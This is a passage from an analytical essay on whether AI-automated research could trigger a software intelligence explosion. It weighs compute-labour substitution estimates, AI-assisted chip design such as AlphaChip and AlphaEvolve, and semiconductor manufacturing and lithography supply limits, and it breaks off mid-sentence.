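K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so that research effort is also 1. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

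research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and research effort approaches 2, so adding AI researchers can at most double it. For any σ below 1, the upper limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The next table compares unlimited labour with a 900-fold increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that increase when AI automates research, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher and each thinking 30 times as fast as a human.

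| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 16-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | No limit |
| 2.58 | About 300-fold | No limit |

When σ is just below 1, a small change in it has an enormous effect on the ceiling but a much smaller effect on what 900 times the labour can achieve. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, the ceiling falls from 2-fold to 1.5-fold at σ = 0.5, and from 16-fold to 5-fold at σ = 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which suggests that the higher weight on compute may be more accurate.

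If effort has a ceiling, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. An elasticity above 1 removes the ceiling, but an explosion still requires AI labour to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so it has no ceiling either.

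### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should use much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity is the percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1 percent rise in that relative wage.

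The main specification gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. This means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. At that elasticity, compute and labour are good substitutes, and fixed hardware would not put a ceiling on research effort.

An alternative specification assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it measures compute in near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as a leading training run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

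The results conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as its price fell, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than researchers' wages. If companies could easily have used more labour instead, the share of their budgets spent on experiments should have fallen, but it did not.

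The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. But Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

An error of this size would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the estimates depend only on changes. If the ratio changed, both results could be wrong. The frontier-experiment result is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio also means the number of such experiments never changed.

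The estimates also come from a period when companies adjusted the balance between human employees and machines, and a 900-fold increase in labour is far outside the range of those adjustments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could directly test how well labour substitutes for compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

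### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment. With abundant labour, a developer could check every design for mistakes before running it, choose the most promising ideas more carefully and stop a test as soon as the result was clear. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, any of them could run tests at that scale.

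However, reducing the compute each experiment needs may not help if frontier models improve just as fast. Whitfill and Wu note that a more efficient algorithm improves research runs and final training runs by the same proportion. The developer can repeat last year's experiments with less compute, but it can also train a better model on the same chips, and it may need to test new ideas on models of that quality. If so, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

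The argument therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run were always as informative as full-size ones, a developer could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same hardware.

In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to the number of useful experiments. If AI researchers learned ten times as much from the same compute, the 2-fold ceiling would become a 20-fold one. But a single improvement of this kind would still leave a ceiling. To keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

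Results from small models can also be misleading. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, so comparing small models would have understated it. It is harder to predict which of several designs will be best at a much larger scale than to predict how a larger version of one chosen design will perform, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale would also bring less benefit if hardware stayed fixed.

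Some kinds of research need fewer large experiments. Developers can often test prompts, fine-tuning methods and the software around an AI agent on a model they have already trained. Eth and Davidson expect a higher r if such improvements can add a lot of capability. They also think AI researchers might abandon machine learning for methods that need little or no training, though this is much more speculative.

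AI researchers seem to expect limited compute to slow their progress without stopping it. Researchers interviewed by Davidson and Houlden thought that having a tenth of their compute would make their progress 40 percent slower. In another survey, five researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, averaging about 5-fold. If software accounts for half of all progress, a 5-fold speed-up from software alone would require software to advance about ten times as fast.

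Such an increase would be impossible with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, because research effort could at most double. The respondents must therefore expect compute and labour to substitute for each other more easily, or expect AI researchers to learn more from each experiment. These are guesses by a few people about a situation nobody has experienced. After considering several such estimates, Davidson and Houlden assumed that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

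Training the next model also takes time, often several months. Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take 20 days and still have ten times the effective compute of the original. When Davidson and Houlden required training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled, their forecasts barely changed. This assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs, which may be difficult if each batch of data can be processed only after the previous one.

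### A threshold of 15 percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose an elasticity of substitution. They ask how much an improvement in AI currently raises research productivity, and measure the improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

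They calculate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the returns equal 1. From the relationship between training compute and index scores, they estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, adds 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

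Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example. Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one made its research 15 percent more productive.

The researchers roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost 12-fold gain over those 16 points.

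The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from employees' own impressions, and because research speeds up less than engineers' productivity does, since it needs compute as well as labour. Workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would amount to only 2 to 4 percent per point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate discussed earlier, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it.

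The gain per point is also probably rising. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but could in the near future.

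Even if the gain passed 15 percent, it might later fall back below that level. The calculation is based on today's balance between research labour and compute. As AI labour becomes more abundant, a shortage of experiments could reduce the value of each further point, and the acceleration would then be temporary.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single measure of AI progress can hide a bottleneck. His model divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

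A software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but the work that only humans can do limits overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers it can support does not grow.

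Tadepalli calculates a separate return, similar to r, for each. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff, using natural logarithms, and gets 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the required value of 1.

He measures capability with METR's time horizon. Based on the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. After removing the horizon growth that came from more compute, he finds a return of 3.45.

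Both conditions held in 49 percent of the 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest did.

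All the model's compute goes to running AI researchers and none to testing their ideas, so it can't show whether a lack of experiments would stop an explosion. If progress also required a fixed supply of experiments, the conditions for an explosion would probably be harder to meet, and an efficiency return of 1.07 only narrowly meets the model's existing conditions. But Tadepalli counts an AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain, and such an AI might be especially good at making progress with few experiments.

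### How much progress fixed hardware would allow

An explosion could run into limits and still bring years of progress in a short time. Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI automated research, with compute held constant, and compared the results with the recent pace of AI progress from hardware and software combined.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of it happening within a year | Chance of it happening within four months |
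|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

They attribute half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They also estimate, partly by comparing AI training with human learning, that training efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits, though they describe this estimate as massively uncertain.

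To give a sense of scale, they cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might let a developer run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. At the recent pace, an increase of that size would take about six years.

These forecasts depend on an elasticity of 1, but the acceleration could still be significant if research effort had a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.8 and equal weights, research effort can rise at most 16-fold. If AI labour immediately raises it to that ceiling, software progress becomes only about 5.3 times as fast in Davidson and Houlden's central case, because AI researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The pace then falls by 16 percent each time software doubles.

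Under these assumptions, software progress would take about 14 months to slow to its old pace. In that time, software would advance as much as it previously did in 2.4 years. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a 2-fold ceiling, the boost would last only about six months and bring seven months' worth of progress at the old pace.

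## AI-designed chips and the hardware trend

The fifth premise is that AI will not break the hardware trend during takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they expect an advanced AI to find much better chip designs. Whether that could happen quickly depends on which parts of chip development AI can speed up.

### The stages of chip development

| Stage | What engineers do | What they wait for |
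|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose the chip's main parts and how data moves between them | Simulations of typical workloads |
| Logic design | Write code that describes the circuits | Mostly their own work |
| Verification | Check that the circuits do what the specification requires | Simulations with a pass-or-fail result |
| Physical layout | Position the circuits and wires on the silicon | Software runs of hours to weeks |
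| Manufacturing process | Develop the materials, machines and steps for making better transistors | Trial production of real wafers |

When the layout is finished, the company sends it to a factory, a step called *tape-out*. The first samples come back months later and may contain errors that the simulations missed.

AI helps most with logic design and verification. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that these stages consist largely of writing and testing code, and that the tests give quick, definite results. Layout is harder because a single run of the software can take days or weeks, and engineers have to trade speed against power and area.

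New manufacturing processes depend most on physical experiments, but AI can speed up the simulations that guide those experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company Substrate used Google's AI system to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. Engineers still have to make and measure wafers.

The stages that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to reach tape-out, and logic design and verification take 12 of them. If AI made those two stages ten times faster, the chip would still take about 13 months.

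### AlphaChip and its baselines

Google has used AI for physical chip layout since 2020. Its AlphaChip program places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, on a grid one at a time. It receives a score for the finished layout and learns from many attempts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that the program takes hours to produce layouts that would take people weeks or months, and that its layouts match or beat human ones. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPU chips.

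Google's original paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared its method with an academic placement program called RePlAce, a layout by professional designers, and *simulated annealing*. This older technique makes random changes, keeps those that improve the layout, and accepts changes that make it worse less and less often as it runs. Critics thought Google had used weak versions of the competing methods. An internal Google study from 2022 claimed that properly implemented simulated annealing did better than the new method.

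Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion, but Google's researchers rejected their test. They objected that the outside team had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other layouts, had used too little computing power and older manufacturing technologies, and might have stopped training too early. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated the test to answer these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice the recommended number of rounds and added designs for a 7-nanometre process.

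The main comparison covered nine cases, with three designs each tested in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases and scored better in six on the overall measure that AlphaChip learns to optimise. AlphaChip did better on signal timing in six cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases, taking less than 12 hours for each layout. In one case, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and under three for a commercial program.

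This is good evidence that AlphaChip is not generally superhuman at layout, but it leaves open how well the program works on TPUs, because Google has not released the TPU designs it trains the program on, and practice on similar blocks could help a great deal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also criticises AlphaChip for learning too little from each attempt. Even by Google's account, the measured benefits are faster layout and shorter wires, which are weak evidence of how much more computing a dollar buys.

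### AlphaEvolve's circuits and kernels

AlphaEvolve, the system that Substrate used, improves code by having language models propose changes to a program, scoring the results with automatic tests, and using the best versions as the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important *kernel*, a small program that controls a chip's calculations, by 23 percent. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. At 49 percent annual growth in price-performance, a 1 percent saving equals nine days of hardware progress.

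AlphaEvolve found a better method of assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, equivalent to about six days of progress. It also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformers, by up to 32.5 percent. Both improvements make existing chips more useful without changing the chips themselves.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to hardware was small. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Conventional design software found the same simplification at a later stage, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, and that one of AlphaEvolve's more counterintuitive circuits had gone into the next generation of the chip. Google DeepMind gave no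 figure for the effect on performance, and Google measured all the gains reported here itself.

### Chips designed with AI in 2026

The most prominent case of 2026 is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI says the design took nine months and that its own models sped up the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years.

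It is hard to know how much of the difference came from AI. Broadcom, which turned the design into silicon, already had long experience with Google's TPUs, and nobody has compared the project with a similar one that did not use AI. HotHardware reports that the next version is due in 2028, so faster design has not yet led to a new chip every nine months.

If AI did save 15 to 27 months, designers could start that much later and use newer ideas. At 49 percent growth a year, starting later would produce a one-time gain of 1.6- to 2.5-fold. The real gain would be smaller, because manufacturing processes would not have advanced any faster.

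Broadcom's chief executive said early samples cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical AI GPU. That would equal 1.7 years of price-performance growth. But OpenAI also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, which could account for some or all of the saving. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes gains in efficiency and throughput over Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though OpenAI's partners and outside customers have not yet published independent tests.

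Companies that sell chip-design software claim much larger speed-ups for individual tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Cadence claims its AI agents shortened one round of verification from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys claims its agents validate circuit code up to 50 times faster than its older tools. But it claims only a twofold gain for the whole process from specification to verified code, or up to fivefold in selected cases. Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer, reports that its engineers became 10 to 30 percent more productive at writing circuit code. All these figures come from the vendors or their customers, and they use different baselines.

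The start-up Architect Labs has handed more of the process to AI. It says that two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and that its AI system then designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other designs. iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) ("AI designed an AI chip by itself") reports that Redwood generated 12.1 tokens a second with a small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano.

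Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood will generate 49 tokens a second, with 3.4 times the Jetson's performance per watt. The projected speed almost exactly equals the FPGA result multiplied by the ratio of the Jetson's clock speed to the FPGA's, so Architect Labs seems to assume that the finished chip will run at about the Jetson's clock speed without losing any efficiency.

The company's second design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite, shows why such projections need testing. Its clock speed fell from 800 megahertz in early estimates to 500 in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. The AI agents tried 58 changes and kept 37. In simulation, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an unnamed, fairly simple processor. On the 15 programs the agents had not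 used to tune the design, the figure fell to 3.83 times. This would still be impressive, but Architect Labs has not yet made the chip or compared it with faster processors.

### The research effort behind the trend

None of these cases has visibly changed the price-performance trend. That is weak evidence about a takeoff, because the smooth past trend depended on research effort that also grew smoothly.

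Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of transistors grew about 35 percent a year throughout, while the effective number of researchers grew about 7 percent a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase in researchers takes 34 years. If AI brought about the same increase within a year or two, we would have little reason to expect transistor growth to stay at 35 percent a year.

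A simple model gives a rough idea of what might happen. Assume that research effort jumps tenfold and then stays constant, while each advance makes the next one harder to find. Then

gain after t years = (1 + β × g × m × t)^(1/β)

Here g is the usual growth rate of 0.35, m is how many times faster progress becomes at first, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress at first, m is 10. The historical figures imply a β of about 0.2 (7 percent divided by 35 percent).

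Researchers probably duplicate some of one another's work. If ten times the researchers make only 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much progress at first, the same history implies a β of 0.1. The last row of the table also assumes that the extra researchers can speed up only half of normal progress, while the other half continues at its old pace.

| Assumption | Gain after one year | Gain after three years | Three-year gain in years of normal progress |
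|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 1.4-fold | 2.9-fold | 3 |
| Ten times the initial progress | 14-fold | 290-fold | 16 |
| 3.2 times the initial progress | 2.9-fold | 18-fold | 8.2 |
| 3.2 times, for half of progress only | 2-fold | 7-fold | 5.6 |

The second row is an extreme case and surely too optimistic. It assumes that researchers can manufacture and test each idea without delay, and it uses transistor counts as a proxy for price-performance. Bloom and colleagues also measured research effort as research spending divided by skilled workers' wages, so their "researchers" include laboratories and equipment. Ten times as much AI labour with the same equipment would therefore raise this measure less than tenfold.

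Even so, a steeper trend can produce larger jumps between chip generations. In the third row, chips released two years apart would differ about 7.4-fold. That equals 5.7 years of normal progress, a discontinuity of 3.7 years beyond the two that passed between releases. Buyers would see a sudden improvement even though the underlying research had advanced continuously.

### Better designs and more chips

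AI could increase the supply of compute by improving chip technology or by helping to produce more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate these two effects in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. In the first type, the software intelligence explosion, AI improves software. In the second it also improves chip technology, and in the third it also expands chip production.

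Better technology raises the performance of each chip, so it could break the price-performance trend directly. More production adds chips of the same quality, which could greatly increase total compute while price-performance stayed on its trend. The fifth premise would then hold, but capability could still grow faster.

Forethought estimates that improvements in chip technology would feed back into AI after a delay of months. That seems reasonable for a new design that existing factories can make. A reader objected that better machines for printing circuits, such as those from the Dutch company ASML, would take longer because they often need new factories, and the researchers agreed.

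The feedback could be strong once the new chips arrive. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio corresponds to r for software, and it is well above the threshold of 1 if more computing power means proportionally more AI researchers. But a new design doesn't improve the chips already in data centres, so even a chip twice as good adds research capacity only as companies manufacture and install it.

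### Physical limits and design costs

Bloom and colleagues' figures already include diminishing returns, but those returns could get worse. As transistors approach the size of a few atoms, researchers may run out of small improvements and need an entirely new technology. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a million-fold in operations per joule before reaching physical limits. At 49 percent a year, a million-fold gain would take about 35 years. That leaves room for a large acceleration, but energy efficiency is only part of price-performance, and the last few improvements may be very hard to reach.

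Design is also a small part of what AI chips cost. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) ("The new loop of recursive self-improvement") puts the worldwide labour cost of chip design at over $80 billion a year, but companies spread that cost over a great many chips. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a design and sells two million chips at $30,000 each. If AI made the design free, the company could lower its price by less than 2 percent, or about two weeks of normal price-performance progress.

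This is a good objection to the idea that cheaper engineering will make chips much cheaper, but it does not apply to better engineering. A design with twice the performance and the same manufacturing cost doubles performance per dollar, however little the designers earn. Such gains can be large. For example, Nvidia's redesigns of 2016 and 2017 together made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times faster.

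Cheaper design would also make specialised chips more practical. If the company in the example needed only 20,000 chips, the design would cost $50,000 per chip. Cutting the design budget to $50 million would reduce that to $2,500, so a developer might be able to afford a chip that suits only its own models.

### Buying hardware from specialists

An AI system might not need to design chips. J. Storrs Hall argued in *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009) that an AI without special skill in hardware should do whatever work it does best and use the money to buy better machines. If 30,000 researchers produce a field's progress, one human-level AI working alone adds almost nothing to it. Hall thought it would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new computers every year. Practice at chip design would not help it catch up, because specialised chip makers would keep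 improving too.

Hall also imagined that 30,000 researchers resigned and used their salaries to rent computers for 30,000 AI replacements. If hardware and software each improved at the rate of Moore's law, the replacements would do the work of about five billion people after ten years. He considered this growth, about 3.3-fold a year, an upper limit, but it was too low. Price-performance is growing 49 percent a year and algorithmic efficiency is tripling, which together give growth of about 4.5-fold a year before AI has taken over the research.

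His argument about trade has held up better. OpenAI relied on Broadcom to turn its Jalapeño design into silicon, and TSMC reportedly makes the chip. Trade makes it less likely that one AI project will secretly develop hardware far ahead of everyone else's, but it doesn't stop the whole industry from speeding up. Chip makers can also use AI researchers, and their customers would then buy better chips without designing any themselves.

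A developer might still gain an advantage if it found a much better design and kept the chips mainly for its own data centres, as Google long did with its TPUs. But it would need enough factory capacity to turn that design into a large lead, and it would have to compete for that capacity with Nvidia and other chip companies.

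## Fabrication lead times and tool supply

The fifth premise, that AI will not break the hardware trend during takeoff, also depends on how quickly companies can manufacture new designs and build more factories.

### From finished design to working data centre

Chip makers publish few exact figures for the stages of production, so the times below are rough assumptions for a complex AI chip that needs only minor corrections.

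| Stage | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | A supplier makes the plates that carry the circuit patterns | 1 month |
| First wafers | The factory builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs | 4 months |
| Testing | Engineers check the first samples and correct small errors | 3 months |
| Volume wafers | The factory repeats the process in large quantities | 4 months |
| Packaging | A packaging plant joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory and tests them | 1 month |
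| Installation | Manufacturers assemble servers, and technicians install them | 2 months |

These stages add up to 15 months. A serious error would require new masks and new wafers, adding about five months. A company willing to risk wasting wafers could start volume production before testing ended and save up to three months.

The total also assumes that memory, a building and electricity are ready when the chips arrive. If they aren't, the wait can be much longer, since a large data centre alone usually takes one to two years to build.

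The designer also needs manufacturing capacity. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers now work with the company at least two to three years in advance. Nvidia could use capacity it had already booked to make a better design, while a newcomer would have to persuade another customer to give up capacity.

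A design that needs a new manufacturing process takes even longer. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), developing a process such as its planned A14, building the factories and increasing output takes five to seven years. A14 should reach volume production in 2028. Compared with the company's current best process, it will fit almost 20 percent more circuitry into the same area and run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power. Together these gains give about a third more performance per unit of area after almost three years, or roughly 11 percent a year. Most of the recent 49 percent annual growth in price-performance must therefore have come from other sources, mainly better chip designs, which AI can influence sooner.

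### New factories

Wei, quoted by the industry site SemiWiki, says it takes two to three years to build a factory and another one to two years to raise its output. A company that breaks ground today should therefore expect full production in three to five years.

TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, installing and adjusting the machines will take at least a year and a half.

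Factory construction looks faster in Taiwan. In October 2026, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to United Daily News (2026). That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than Wei's estimate for construction alone. The dates suggest that a company with experienced builders and suitable land can add capacity faster than the usual figures imply, although TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand, and building a factory from nothing could take longer.

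### Lithography machines

New factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, of which 44 were the standard type and four were a newer type that prints finer details. ASML (2026) expects to have the capacity for about 65 standard machines in 2026. It plans to increase that by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and is studying a similar increase for 2028, to about 110. If both increases happen, ASML will make about 195 standard machines in those two years, compared with 151 in the previous three.

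At the end of 2025, ASML had a €38.8 billion backlog of machine orders, 1.6 times its machine sales for that year (ASML, 2026). MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* puts the EUV share at €25.5 billion. That would buy roughly 100 EUV machines at the average price of those sold in the third quarter of 2026, about €240 million.

*ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that ASML no longer expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fully meet demand. Some customers already want to order machines for 2030. TSMC, however, said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans because it arranges purchases with its suppliers well in advance. Both statements could be true if TSMC has secured the machines it needs and smaller buyers have to wait.

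ASML's machines are also getting faster. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If every machine ASML sold were the new model, this speedup and a 30 percent increase in the number of machines would together raise the printing capacity it adds in a year by as much as 47 percent.

### Shortages in late 2026

Making more wafers would not immediately produce more AI chips, because packaging was also scarce. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, places processors and high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared base. NOWnews (2026) reports that CoWoS supply still fell short in October, although TSMC had been expanding it substantially every year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC promised to ensure sufficient capacity, but gives no date for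 the end of the shortage.

Wei's comments about competitors suggest that packaging was the tighter limit. In July he said that rival packaging methods would help TSMC sell more wafers, according to a transcript published by Statementdog (2026). They could do so only if some customers were unable to get their wafers packaged.

Memory makers are expanding too. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales of equipment for making memory to rise about 75 percent in 2026. But ASML's chief executive said its leading customers expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least the end of 2028. Those customers make processors as well as memory, so the forecast covers more than high-bandwidth memory. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that TSMC expects shortages through 2027, and adds that cables and voltage regulators are also hard to obtain.

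The evidence on electricity is less clear. NOWnews reports that TSMC sent teams to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and power supplies, and that the teams came back reassured. TSMC has a strong reason to check, because customers without power would eventually stop buying chips. But cloud companies competing for scarce wafers have a reason to make their preparations sound complete. Where a site needs its own large power plant, Epoch AI's estimate of two to three years still applies.

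### AI's share of factory output

AI computing has been able to grow faster than the chip industry because AI companies have taken a larger share of existing production. This can be written as

new AI computing power = factory output × AI's share × computing power per unit of output

Measuring output in dollars lets us use TSMC's published figures. AI chips made up a "high-teens" percentage of its revenue in 2025. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its AI chip revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, and its total revenue by about 25 percent a year. If AI chip revenue grows 57 percent a year, its share of total revenue grows by about 26 percent a year.

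AI's share of TSMC's revenue had probably risen well above the 2025 level by late 2026. TSMC counts AI chips as part of high-performance computing, a category that also includes ordinary server processors. That category grew from 58 percent of revenue in 2025 to 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026). AI chips provided about 21 percent of TSMC's total revenue if they kept the same share of the category, or about 42 percent if they accounted for all the growth in the category's revenue.

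Even if AI took over every other customer's production at TSMC, its share would increase only 2.4- to 4.7-fold. Smartphones alone still provided 21 percent of TSMC's revenue, and their makers will not all give up their capacity. If AI could take at most half of TSMC's output, it would reach that limit in nine months to four years at the forecast rates.

Once AI's share of TSMC's revenue can no longer rise, growth has to come from more factory output and better chips. If TSMC's total revenue grows 25 percent a year and AI price-performance grows 49 percent, new AI computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year. If price-performance returned to its older growth rate of 33 percent, that would fall to about 1.7-fold. With price-performance growing 49 percent and AI's share still rising, the same calculation gives 2.3-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI has observed since 2024.

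These estimates use revenue as a rough measure of production. Some of TSMC's revenue growth comes from higher prices, so its physical output grows more slowly. But TSMC's total revenue was on course to rise 44 percent in 2026, much faster than the long-term forecast. Rapid growth in its total output would leave more room for AI than these estimates suggest.

### A design twice as good

Suppose an AI finishes a chip design on day one that offers twice the performance per dollar of every other design ready at that time. The comparison must be with other designs at the same stage because price-performance would normally improve about 1.65-fold during the 15 months before installation. A design only twice as good as the chips already on sale would therefore have a lead of only about 20 percent when it was installed.

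How fast the new chip spreads depends on three further assumptions:

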